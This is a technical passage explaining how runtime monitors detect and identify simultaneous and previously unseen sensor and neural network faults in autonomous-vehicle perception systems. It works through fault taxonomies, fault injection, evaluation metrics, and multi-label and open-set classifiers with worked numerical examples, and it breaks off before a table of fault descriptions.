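# Detecting simultaneous and novel failures in learned perception systems

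## Faults, failures and what a monitor has to decide

A learned perception system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of which objects are nearby, where they are and how fast they move. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots depend on such systems, and in most of them neural networks trained on recorded examples do much of the processing. Sensors and networks can both go wrong, sometimes several at once and sometimes in ways nobody has recorded before. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks for these problems while the vehicle is moving, so that it can slow down, stop or hand over control in time.

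Suppose mud covers the middle of a car's camera window, a knock has turned its lidar by one degree on its mount, and a broken-down van stands in the lane ahead. The camera image goes to a neural network that puts a three-dimensional box around each obstacle, with a class and a confidence score. The van is behind the mud, so the network produces no box. The lidar's point cloud goes to another network, which finds the van but puts it in the wrong place. An error of one degree shifts the van sideways by 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 2.6 metres at 150 metres, which is most of a lane. A fusion module merges the two lists of obstacles, usually with a third from the radar, and passes the result to the planning software. The fused list may well contain a van in the next lane. The camera could have corrected the lidar's position for the van if its window had been clean. Its miss would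 also have mattered much less if the lidar had been straight.

Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, has this layout. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) ran Apollo's perception software in a driving simulator to test monitors. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that a fault early in a perception pipeline propagates through it, so the module with the wrong output is often not where the fault began.

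### Fault, error and failure

The vocabulary comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or a larger system fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour as a result of a fault. In the car, the turned lidar is the fault, the 2.6 metres are the error, and the failure is that the planner no longer has an obstacle list it can rely on. A fault does not always cause a failure. On an empty road the lidar is still turned, but there are no obstacles for it to place in the wrong lane.

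The mud fits this scheme less well, because nothing inside the camera has malfunctioned. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of a software vendor's manual, includes a note that an error can also arise from unforeseen operating conditions. But ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when every part works as built but the design is inadequate for the situation.

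Learned models make the companion standard necessary. As Antonante and colleagues explain, a neural network can run without any code or hardware error and still give a wrong prediction on an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data. One of their simulated scenes has an overturned truck lying across the lane, based on a real crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit one. A network could miss the truck if almost all the trucks in its training data were upright, and inspecting the chip or the program would reveal no defect.

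The border between the two standards matters little for a monitor, since the van is missing from the camera's list either way. Research on perception therefore tends to use "fault" broadly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explicitly extends the word to outside conditions that corrupt a sensor's output. Antonante and colleagues extend it to a network that runs correctly but gives a wrong answer. In this usage, the mud, fog and the unfamiliar truck are all faults.

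### Where sensor faults come from

Possenti and colleagues sort the faults of outward-facing sensors by root cause, in five categories.

| Category | Root cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Wear or damage inside the sensor | An ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range |
| Environmental | Conditions outside the sensor | Mud on a camera's window hides part of the scene |
| Calibration | Wrong or drifting alignment and imaging parameters | A radar's beam axis no longer matches its mounting, so echoes appear at the wrong angle |
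| Software | Errors in the sensor's own firmware | A lidar loses data packets, and sectors of the point cloud go missing |
| Synergistic | Interaction between faults of different origin | Moisture condenses in a cracked camera lens, and the crack and the film scatter light together |

The mud on the car is therefore environmental, and the turned lidar is a calibration fault. Some of the borders between categories are conventional. Vibration that makes a loose sensor wobble counts as environmental, while a lasting shift between sensors counts as calibration. A timing offset between two sensors counts as software because it starts in the firmware.

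A fault's origin also affects how visible it is. Mud leaves a patch in the image, and lost packets leave a gap in the point cloud. A misaligned lidar still produces a clean, sharp point cloud, but every point is slightly off. Possenti and colleagues note that under calibration faults each sensor still appears healthy. Slow drift is harder to notice than a sudden knock because the vehicle keeps operating while its sensors gradually fall out of agreement. Faults also vary in duration. A cracked lens is permanent, while glare passes within seconds, so a monitor also has to decide how long a symptom must last before it counts.

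The synergistic category has the weakest support of the five. Possenti and colleagues derived its entries by combining single faults on paper and illustrated them with synthetic examples from their own fault injection toolkit. The entries therefore describe plausible interactions more than documented ones. One entry, a misaligned sensor in fog, resembles the case of the muddy, crooked car.

The taxonomy also covers nothing beyond the sensor. Its software category excludes the neural network, so it has no class for a detector misreading a good image. A monitor for the whole perception system needs a taxonomy that includes such errors.

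### The state of the system as a vector

Antonante and colleagues draw up such a list for Apollo's obstacle detection. Each entry is a failure mode, a specific way in which a module or its output can go wrong, and at any moment it is either active (1) or inactive (0). These values form the fault state vector *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ), which is all zeros when nothing is wrong.

The set-up has four modules: a lidar detector, a camera detector, a radar detector and a fusion module. Each module has one failure mode of its own, and the list of obstacles it produces has three more: misdetection (a missing or ghost obstacle), misposition (an obstacle more than 2.5 metres from its true place) and misclassification (a wrong class, such as a cyclist labelled as a car). That makes 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 failure modes. In principle, each can be present or absent independently of the others, which gives 2¹⁶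 = 65,536 possible states.

The state vector for the car with the mud needs only four entries: camera misdetection, camera misposition, lidar misdetection and lidar misposition. When the van is 150 metres away, the state is (1, 0, 0, 1). At 50 metres, the lidar's offset has shrunk below the 2.5-metre threshold and the state is (1, 0, 0, 0), although the lidar is just as crooked. The vector describes errors in the output at a given moment, as defined by a threshold an engineer chose, and reflects the car's mechanical condition only indirectly.

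In practice, 65,536 is an upper bound. Antonante and colleagues label a module as failing exactly when its output has at least one active failure mode, so the twelve output entries determine the four module entries, leaving 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. One missed van therefore sets two entries to 1, the camera output's and the camera module's, so two active entries need not mean two separate breakdowns. The 1,650 samples they collected for monitors working on single moments cannot contain all 4,096 states, and each further failure mode can double the number of states. This is the basic reason why simultaneous faults are hard to learn from examples, and why a monitor usually outputs one yes-or-no value per failure mode instead of treating every combination as a separate class.

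Fault detection means determining whether the vector *f* contains a 1, and fault identification means determining which entries are 1. Correct identification therefore includes detection, but an alarm alone doesn't show which fault occurred. Antonante and colleagues give practical reasons for identifying faults: a missed car on the far side of a divided highway matters less than a missed pedestrian straight ahead, engineers want to know which module to improve, and after a crash, investigators have to reconstruct what happened.

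However, identifying only one of two faults can be worse than raising an alarm that identifies neither. An alarm alone is a reason to brake. If the monitor identifies the mud on the camera but misses the misaligned lidar, the vehicle would sensibly rely more on the lidar and so steer by the wrong position.

All of this assumes that somebody has listed the failure modes in advance. Antonante and colleagues regard the assumption as mild, because a designer can always add an entry called "unknown failure mode". This provides a notation for new faults, but most of the difficulty with them is in determining what evidence would switch the entry from 0 to 1.

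### Three kinds of novelty

"Unseen" can mean three different things in this field, and a monitor may cope with one of them and be useless for another.

A novel combination consists of known faults that never occurred together in the training data. For example, the monitor was trained on muddy windows and on turned lidars, but never on both at once. Its output format can represent the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 1). Whether the monitor produces that answer depends on how the fault signatures, the patterns that each fault leaves in the data, change when they overlap.

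A novel fault type has no training examples. A monitor trained to recognize mud, fog and misalignment, for example, has no correct label for false points that another vehicle's lidar injects into the car's own lidar data. The best it can do is report a fault outside its list. Without that option, it has to report the wrong fault or report nothing.

A known fault under new conditions already has an entry and training examples, but its signature in the data is different. For example, mud that the monitor learned to recognise in daylight produces a different pattern at night against oncoming headlights.

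The last two are easy to confuse. Antonante and colleagues describe one of their test scenes, a deer crossing the road, as novel to their monitor because they kept it out of the training data. But the fault in that scene was a camera detector missing an obstacle, and misdetection was already on the list. The scene therefore tests the monitor under new conditions, but not on a type of fault missing from the list.

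### Measuring a monitor

Precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of actual faults that it catches. If mud is present in 100 of 1,000 frames and the monitor flags 90 frames, 72 of them correctly, its precision is 72/90, or 80 per cent, and its recall is 72/100, or 72 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all frames it classifies correctly, is 95.4 per cent. This overstates how well the monitor detects mud, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 90 per cent of frames.

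When there are several faults, evaluators can either pool all the labels into one score or score each fault separately and average the results. *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (2025), on multi-label tasks in driving, uses both versions of the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pooling can almost completely hide poor detection of a rare fault. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 muddy frames and 1 of 10 frames with a turned lidar, its pooled recall is 91/110, or 83 per cent, while the average of the two separate recalls is 50 per cent.

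The Hamming distance counts the entries in which the monitor's vector differs from the true one. If the true vector is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the monitor outputs (1, 0, 1, 0), the distance is 2. Antonante and colleagues use this count, whereas *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* divides it by the number of labels, which gives 0.5 in this example.

Under either convention, the measure can hide differences in how monitors handle simultaneous faults. Suppose two faults are active throughout 100 frames. Monitor A misses both faults in 10 frames, and monitor B misses one fault in 20. Each makes 20 wrong entries, for an average distance of 0.2 per frame. Yet A reports no fault at all in 10 frames, whereas B always reports at least one. A also gets the complete state right in 90 frames, compared with 80 for B. *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (2025)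 attributes this to the measure scoring each label separately, without accounting for correlations between labels.

Many monitors produce a graded score, so somebody has to choose the threshold for an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of normal samples that trigger a false alarm. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. If two faulty samples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the faulty sample scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

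Precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare faults are. If one frame in 1,000 is faulty, a monitor with 95 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false alarm rate will catch 95 of the 100 faults in 100,000 frames and raise 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms will be correct. A monitor can therefore have a high AUROC on a test set that is half faults and still raise so many false alarms on the road that drivers would switch it off.

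### Four sources of evidence

Classifiers trained on labelled faults compare current data with the recorded signatures of named faults. Anomaly detectors measure how far current data is from recordings of normal operation. Cross-checks look for disagreement between redundant modules whose outputs should match, such as the camera's and the lidar's lists of obstacles. Monitors that predict harm to the task estimate how a perception error will affect what the vehicle is about to do, whatever caused the error.

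## Classifiers trained on labelled fault signatures

Most of the sensor faults that a fleet of cars will have next winter also occurred last winter. Sensor windows get dirty, mounts work loose and firmware drops data packets. Classifiers trained on labelled examples can identify such faults by name, which supporters of the approach value because each fault needs its own response. A dirty window needs washing and a turned lidar needs recalibrating, whereas a camera dazzled at the end of a tunnel recovers within a frame or two if the software waits.

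Safavi, Safavi and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Sensor Fault Detection, Identification, Isolation and Health Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a vehicle with an accurate picture of its own state can reconfigure itself around its healthy systems, and that maintenance can go straight to the faulty part. Some fusion networks already learn to give less weight to poor inputs, but Possenti and colleagues point out that this masks the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor or the type of fault, so mud on a sensor window, for example, stays there. Training on labels also teaches a classifier what to ignore. A mud detector would not be expected to respond to a street full of people in carnival costume, even though the scene looks nothing like ordinary traffic.

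The argument is only as good as the list of faults, and as the examples of each fault on it.

### Making the examples

Real examples of faults are scarce because sensors work properly most of the time, and driving for months with a misaligned lidar just to collect data is impractical. Possenti and colleagues find that the public datasets concentrate on bad weather and contain few hardware or software faults. Researchers therefore inject faults by corrupting a clean recording with a program and using the program's log as the label. They can also inject faults into a running system. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran driving software with and without injected sensor faults and searched for safety violations that the faults had caused. Such results can help engineers decide which faults to label.

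Possenti and colleagues released an injection toolkit with their taxonomy. Each of its 94 routines reproduces a fault's symptoms in recordings from Boreas, a public driving dataset.

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Environmental | 13 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Synergistic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
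| Total | 41 | 27 | 26 | 94 |

Faults that vary in strength come in four severity levels, from mild to extreme. Some of the levels are based on a physical formula. For fog, the lidar routine multiplies the intensity of a return from distance *r* by exp(−2σ*r*), where σ describes how quickly the fog dims light and the 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. It also deletes every return from beyond the visibility distance, 3.912/σ. With σ = 0.04 per metre, the visibility is about 98 metres, and a return from 50 metres keeps less than 2 per cent of its intensity. For many other faults, the developers simply chose stronger parameters for each level.

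The toolkit applies a fault to an unbroken run of frames, called a burst, and records the fault, its category, the affected part and the severity for every frame. Bursts matter because some faults are visible only across several frames. To simulate a silent camera failure, for example, the toolkit repeats the last good frame. Each repeated frame looks normal by itself, so a classifier that takes one image at a time cannot detect the failure.

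The toolkit offers less for simultaneous faults, since each frame receives at most one. The only exceptions, in effect, are the nine synergistic routines, which merge two causes into one symptom. Because the program handles the three sensors independently, a user could in principle let a camera burst overlap with a lidar burst, but putting two freely chosen faults in the same image would require changing the scheduler.

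Possenti and colleagues describe the routines as proxies for observable symptoms. They have not calibrated the severity levels against measurements of degraded sensors, so "severe" mud and "severe" laser wear are not equally bad in any measurable sense. Their paper gives only qualitative examples, on one frame per sensor, and reports no classifier trained with the toolkit. They write that any diagnosis trained on synthetic faults still needs validation on real degraded data. A network trained on artificial mud might, for instance, learn to recognise the way the program draws the edges of a blob.

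### From data to an alarm

A classifier can take raw sensor data or features computed from it. One useful feature is a residual, the difference between a measurement and its expected value. For a lidar turned by one degree, the sideways gap between where the lidar and the camera place an obstacle is a residual. The gap grows with distance, but the gap divided by the distance stays at about 0.0175, the tangent of one degree, so this ratio is a steadier signature of misalignment than the gap itself. One fault can also erase the signature of another. If mud hides an obstacle from the camera, the lidar's measurement can't be compared with the camera's, and there is no residual to reveal the misalignment.

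Training then adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The main risk at this stage is data leakage, in which the test set shares something with the training set that real-world data would not. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes leakage in tests that use a popular collection of vibration recordings from motor bearings. Many published tests had recordings of the same damaged bearing in both the training and test sets, so a network could recognise the bearing instead of the damage. In earlier work that the paper cites, accuracy fell from 95 to 53 per cent when the test used different damaged bearings. Part of that fall may have occurred because the stricter split also tested the networks on sizes of damage they had not trained on.

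The same mistake is easy to make with injected camera faults. In the toolkit, a cracked lens keeps the same cracks throughout a burst, so all frames from one burst should go into either the training set or the test set.

Finally, each fault needs a probability threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the network gives a probability *p* that the lidar is misaligned, a false alarm has loss *L*_F and a missed fault has loss *L*_M. Raising an alarm has the lower expected loss when *p* · *L*_M is larger than (1 − *p*) · *L*_F, so the threshold is *L*_F / (*L*_F + *L*_M). The threshold is 0.05 for a misaligned lidar if missing it is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.2 for a dirty window if missing it is four times as bad.

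This rule assumes that the output is a true probability, but injecting faults into the training data usually makes that assumption false. Safavi and colleagues, for example, balanced their training data until healthy and faulty signals were almost equally common. An output of 0.98 from such a network means odds of 49 to 1 if half of all signals are faulty. If only one in 1,000 is faulty on the road, the same evidence gives odds of 49 to 999, or a probability of about 5 per cent. Engineers have to correct the outputs for the real frequency of each fault, which they often don't know, or set the thresholds using recordings from ordinary driving.

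### One answer or several

The network's last layer gives each class *k* a score *z*ₖ, and there are two common ways of turning scores into probabilities. A softmax makes the classes compete:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, which suits classes that exclude one another. A sigmoid treats each score by itself:

*p*ₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₖ))

Several sigmoids can be close to 1 at the same time, or all close to 0.

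If a car has a dirty camera window and a misaligned lidar, a network that has learned both signatures well might give a score of 4 to dirt, 4 to misalignment and 0 to "healthy". Since exp(4) is about 54.6, a softmax would give each fault 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.6 + 1), or about 0.495, and leave about 0.01 for "healthy". Neither fault would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A separate sigmoid for each fault would give both about 0.98, well above the threshold.

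Lowering the softmax threshold to 0.4 would make the classifier report both faults, but its output would still be ambiguous. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 4, 4 and 0 produce the same output as 0, 0 and −4, even though the second set is only weak evidence for either fault. An output of 0.50 for each fault can therefore mean that both are present, or that one is present and the scores don't show which. The sigmoids distinguish these cases, giving 0.98 for each fault in the first and 0.50 for each in the second.

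Rosa and colleagues recommend the multi-label form for bearings because a bearing can be damaged in several places. They train a yes-or-no detector for each type of fault. "Healthy" needs no output of its own because it means that every detector outputs no. Each detector's negative examples include the other faults, so a mud detector learns to distinguish mud from fog as well as from a clean window. But if every training example contains a single fault, signs of a turned lidar may count as evidence against mud.

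A softmax can handle simultaneous faults if each combination becomes a class, with "dirt and misalignment" as a fourth option next to the three above. That works for two faults, but the toolkit's 94 routines would give up to 94 × 93 / 2 = 4,371 pairs and 134,044 triples. Collecting 100 examples of each would take over 400,000 recordings for the pairs and over 13 million for the triples, without varying the severity or the weather. The true numbers are somewhat lower, because nine routines already combine causes and some faults rule each other out. A multi-label classifier needs only 94 outputs, but it still has to give the right answers when signatures overlap. Experiments would have to show whether training on single faults is enough for that.

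Separate detectors also ignore any tendency of faults to occur together. A classifier chain puts the detectors in order and passes each answer on to the next detector as an extra input. *Multi-label Classification for Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Electrical Machines* (Dineva, Mosavi and colleagues, 2019) compared the two designs in an early experiment on industrial machinery. The two faults were an unbalanced load and a misaligned shaft, which are hard to separate because both can make a machine vibrate at its rotation frequency. The chain did no better than separate decision trees, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.88 against 0.83 and 0.89. The training set had only 64 examples and the best accuracy overall was 73 per cent, so the experiment provides little evidence about chains in general.

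### Seventeen faults in a train

*Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning* (Rico, Raghavan and Jayavelu, 2025) reports a much larger test of separate detectors, using recordings from a test rig for a subway train's transmission, with 21 channels of vibration and motor current. The rig has a motor, a gearbox and two axle boxes, one on each side, which house the wheel bearings. These four components can have 17 different faults, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible states. The dataset contains 42 of them. Rico and colleagues call all 42 "compound faults", but one is the healthy state and 16 are single faults, which leaves 25 real combinations.

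Their method has four steps:

1. They choose channels by physical connection. The motor's detectors, for example, leave out the vibration of the left axle box, which does not touch the motor.
2. They cut the recordings into slices of one second and use a Fourier transform to turn each slice into a spectrum, which gives the strength of the vibration at each frequency.
3. They read the train's speed from the motor current and scale the spectrum to the range that is normal for that speed.
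4. They pass the spectrum to 17 small convolutional networks, each with one sigmoid output for one fault.

The initial training set had three samples of each single fault. After slicing, most detectors trained on 40 to 70 slices with the fault they were meant to detect and more than 800 without it, so Rico and colleagues used a loss function that weights the two groups differently.

The detectors gave the right answer 97.67 per cent of the time on 102 test samples with single faults, and 93.93 per cent of the time on 252 samples that also included combinations. The drop is more serious than it looks, because a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, by the paper's counts. Each sample needs 17 answers, so the detectors averaged about one wrong answer per sample on the larger set, up from 0.4 on the single faults.

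Rico and colleagues prefer a combined score called Z, which gives a weight of 0.4 to accuracy and 0.2 each to precision, recall and F1. It fell from 0.954 to 0.887. The second figure implies an average of about 0.85 for precision, recall and F1, so the detectors had learned much more than to answer "no". The spectra were essential to this, because without the Fourier transform, accuracy on the larger test was 76 per cent, well below what always answering "no" would have achieved.

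Only 5 of the 25 combinations occurred in training. The published scores pool the other 20 with everything else, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from combinations new to the detectors.

The detector for the fault in the right axle box performed poorly, which Rico and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples, four slices in training. But in the training data the fault also always occurred together with a short circuit in the motor and a damaged bearing in the left axle box, so a detector could have learned the traces of those faults instead. Similarly, a detector trained on a camera fault recorded only in rain could learn to detect the rain.

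### Classifiers for vehicle sensors

Published classifiers for cars handle fewer faults. In *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, Morales and Habibi (2025) classify the severity of the damage rather than its type. They corrupted recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. They made the images blurred, too bright, too dark or grainy. In the radar data, they added ghost points, deleted weak points and shifted the rest. Two small networks, one for the camera and one for the radar, then classified the data into 11 levels of degradation, from 0 to 100 per cent.

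The camera network found the exact level in 62 per cent of 10,086 test images, and the radar network in 21 per cent of 2,145 point clouds. Random guessing would give 9 per cent. The paper's overall accuracy of 54.4 per cent overstates the radar network's performance, because the test has almost five times as many images as point clouds. However, the measure is strict, since an answer one level off counts as wrong, and for the radar one level is only one decibel of signal-to-noise ratio.

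The training set was also narrow for its size. Its total of 19,680 images equals 480 × 41, which is consistent with 480 original images from two scenes, each in one clean copy and in four kinds of damage at ten levels. If so, no image had two kinds of damage at once. The network also outputs only the level of damage, not the kind, so it loses the main advantage of labelled faults. It gives the same output for 60 per cent grain and 60 per cent blur, even though the usual filter for grain makes an image blurrier.

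Safavi and colleagues did name the faults, in an older study on simpler signals. They took about 35 minutes of driving data from an Audi and used the accelerator pedal, the steering angle and the brake pressure, so their results do not cover cameras, lidar or radar. Into these signals they injected four faults:

- drift, a slow departure from the true value
- hard-over, a jump to the end of the scale
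- erratic behaviour, a large increase in noise
- spikes

Two networks were trained on one city and tested on another, which guards against the kind of leakage that inflated the bearing results. The first, a convolutional network, classified each 2.4-second window as faulty or fault-free. The second then used ten statistical features of a signal to compute five softmax outputs, one for each of the four faults and one for "healthy".

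The first network classified 99.84 per cent of the 8,990 test signals correctly, but 8,680 of the signals were faulty, so a program that always raised an alarm would have scored 96.6 per cent. Identifying the type of fault was harder. Accuracy was lowest for drift, falling to 81 per cent on one sensor (the paper's conclusion gives 73), and stayed above 85 per cent for the other types.

The injected data cover every combination of the three sensors, so two or three can be faulty together. But there are exactly 28 times as many faulty test signals as healthy ones, which matches seven combinations of faulty sensors times four fault types. Sensors that failed together therefore seem to have failed in the same way. Because the second network uses a softmax, it also couldn't have reported both drift and spikes in one signal.

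According to Possenti and colleagues, the method Jin and colleagues presented in 2024 classifies corruptions and alignment errors injected into camera and lidar data, using the radar as a fault-free reference. A trusted reference makes it much easier to decide which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. If slush covers the radar as well, the reference is no longer reliable, and the method might classify a healthy camera as faulty.

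Possenti and colleagues suggest consistency checks between sensors for calibration faults, per-sensor health indicators for hardware and environmental faults, and checks on timestamps and frame order for software faults. They do not propose a single classifier for their whole taxonomy.

### Faults outside the list

All of these classifiers have a closed set of classes, fixed when training ends. For example, a classifier trained only on dirt, misalignment and healthy operation has no class for the bright line that appears across every image after the laser of another car's lidar burns a row of pixels in the camera.

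The softmax probabilities for those three classes must sum to 1. If the bright line produces scores of 1 for dirt, −2 for misalignment and 0 for "healthy", the output is 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26, so the car reports dirt and washes a window that is already clean. If the scores are instead −1, −2 and 2, "healthy" wins with 0.94 and the car takes no action. Training does not prevent either result, because it penalises wrong answers only on the training examples, none of which had burned pixels.

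Separate sigmoid outputs don't have to sum to one, so a classifier that uses them can reject every known fault. If dirt and misalignment both score −2, each sigmoid outputs 0.12 and no alarm goes off. But a car with no faults gives the same output. In a multi-label classifier, "healthy" only means that no known signature was found, and a new type of fault can easily meet that condition.

Adding classes makes this less frequent but doesn't change how it works. Once engineers have recorded burned pixels, they can inject them into other recordings and train another detector. If the detectors are separate networks, like those for the train, the existing ones can stay as they are. This doesn't help the first cars with the fault. For them, the classifier would need a "none of the known classes" output, as an open-set classifier has.

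## Classifiers extended to faults without training examples

Supporters of classifiers argue that they can be extended to faults without training examples, such as burned pixels. An open-set classifier keeps the detectors for dirt and misalignment and can also reject inputs that match neither. Zero-shot diagnosis can also name a fault without any recordings of it, by matching the input to an expert's description.

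### Rejection by distance

Before its last layer computes the class scores, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. In a closed classifier, only the side of the boundary between two classes matters, so an input can be a long way from every training example and still count as dirt. An open-set classifier also takes the distance into account:

1. Engineers train the network on the known faults and on healthy data, often with a penalty that pulls the features of each class into a compact cluster.
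2. For each class *k*, they compute the centre *μ*ₖ of the cluster and its covariance matrix *Σ*ₖ, which describes how widely the features scatter in each direction.
3. The monitor measures how far the features *z* of a new input lie from each centre.
4. It reports the nearest class if the distance is within that class's threshold *t*ₖ, and otherwise reports "unknown".

A common choice for step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the cluster's own spread as its unit:

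*d*ₖ(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*ₖ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)]

Suppose there are only two features, and the cluster for dirt has its centre at (4, 0), with a spread of 1 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. The threshold is 3, and all other clusters are far away. An image with features (6.2, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.2, so the monitor classifies it as dirt. The image with the burned pixels has features (5, 2). Its straight-line distance from the centre is also about 2.2, but dirt images vary less in the second feature, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, and the monitor rejects it.

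Engineers can also base the threshold on the largest distances among the training samples that the network classified correctly. They fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these distances and use it to compute a rejection probability:

*q*(*d*) = 1 − exp(−((*d* − *a*)/*b*)ᵐ) for *d* > *a*

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *m* = 1.5, the first image gets a rejection probability of 0.09 and the burned pixels get 0.95. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, brought distance-based rejection to deep networks for image recognition, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods.

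The rule only works if the new fault changes the features. A network trained to tell dirt from misalignment may discard the detail that distinguishes burned pixels, and if their features come out at (4.2, 0.1), the car washes its window as before. Simultaneous faults can cause the opposite error. If misalignment has its centre at (0, 4) and the two effects add up, a dirty, misaligned car lands at (4, 4), far from both clusters, and the monitor labels the fault "unknown" even though it was trained on both dirt and misalignment.

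### Tests with withheld faults

Researchers test rejection by leaving a fault out of the training data and counting how often the classifier rejects it. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) does this for industrial plants that switch between operating modes, such as different production rates. A fault can leave a different signature in each mode, as mud does by day and by night.

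This makes a single cluster per fault risky. Suppose images of mud gather around (4, 0) by day and (4, 6) by night. A single cluster would be centred at (4, 3), where there are no images of mud, so a new fault that landed there would look like a perfect example of mud. Li and colleagues therefore split each class into as many clusters as it has modes and measure the distance to the nearest cluster.

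Their main data come from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that many studies use as a benchmark. In each of 18 tests, the network was trained on normal operation and 12 faults in two modes, then tested on these and one withheld fault. The withheld faults were the loss of a feed, a randomly varying cooling-water temperature and a fault whose cause the benchmark does not specify. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, counting rejection as correct for a withheld fault. ViM is an older scoring method from image recognition.

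| Data | Withheld, one at a time | Several clusters per class | OpenMax | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chemical plant | 3 faults | 98.03 | 73.15 | 73.87 |
| Simulated stirred-tank reactor | 2 faults | 98.24 | 70.73 | 65.22 |
| Real temperature-control rig | 2 faults | 99.69 | 47.76 | 99.46 |

On the chemical plant, the new method wrongly rejected 1.12 per cent of samples from known states and wrongly accepted 1.28 per cent of samples from withheld faults. The six older methods also rejected fewer than 2 per cent of the known samples on average, but they accepted more than half of the unknown ones. Their accuracy scores overstate how well they detect unknown faults because, under the paper's sampling scheme, about 57 per cent of the test samples came from known states. A classifier that never rejected anything could therefore score about 57 per cent, and OpenMax came within four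 points of that in 6 of the 18 tests.

The extra clusters account for much of the gain. With one cluster per class, average accuracy fell to 89.94 per cent, and accuracy in the worst test fell from 98.42 to 56.52 per cent. However, one cluster did slightly better in six tests.

Some features of the design made the task easier. Training and testing used the same modes, so the results don't show how often the method would reject a known fault in a new mode, such as mud during the first snowfall. Li and colleagues also had to fix the number of modes in advance, which is harder for a car than for a plant. On the real rig, the network had only two known states to learn in each test, and ViM did almost as well. The false rejection rate of 1.12 per cent is low, but in a car processing ten frames a second it would mean about 400 rejected frames an hour, so a monitor would have to wait for several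 in a row before raising an alarm.

Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, did change the conditions. They trained on bearings at one speed or load and tested at another. Their network links samples with similar features in a graph and smooths the features over neighbours. It then rejects an input if either of these holds:

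- *d*₁/*d*₂ > 0.3
- *d*₁ > 3*σ*

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the ordinary distances to the nearest and second-nearest class centres, and *σ* is the learned spread of the nearest class. An input at distance 2 from the dirt centre and 5 from the misalignment centre has a ratio *d*₁/*d*₂ of 0.4, so the first condition rejects it as ambiguous even if it lies well within the dirt cluster.

Zhu and colleagues report one score per test, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes and the accuracy on unknown ones. The score ranged from 94.55 to 98.50 on the Case Western recordings, the collection in which Rosa and colleagues had described leakage, and from 79.68 to 98.83 on a second collection from Paderborn. A score of 79.68 could mean about 80 per cent accuracy on both known and unknown classes, or 95 per cent on known classes and 69 per cent on unknown ones. The difference is important for a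 safety monitor, but readers can't tell from the published scores which case applies.

Many of the "unknown" faults were also fairly similar to the training faults. In three of the eight Case Western tests, every withheld class was a known kind of damage in a different size. In all the Paderborn tests, the network learned inner-ring damage and outer-ring damage separately, and the withheld class was both together. A multi-label classifier could in principle have named both parts of this novel combination. Zhu and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.3 after comparing several values on three of the Paderborn tests that appear in their results. An engineer preparing for a fault that has never occurred has no samples of it to tune the threshold this way.

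### Naming a fault from its description

Rejecting an unfamiliar fault gives a mechanic little information about it. In 2020, Feng and Zhao proposed a way to name industrial faults that have no training examples, and *S2S-FDD* (2026) credits their work with introducing zero-shot fault diagnosis. They borrowed the idea from image recognition, where researchers had used properties such as colour and shape to identify objects without example images. Experts describe every fault by a set of properties, including faults that nobody has recorded. The network learns to predict these properties from recordings of the other faults, and the monitor picks the fault whose description best matches the predictions.

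For cameras, part of the expert's work already exists. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) lists failures by the component in which they arise and their effect on the image, and bright lines from the image sensor are among them. A small table of descriptions might look like this:

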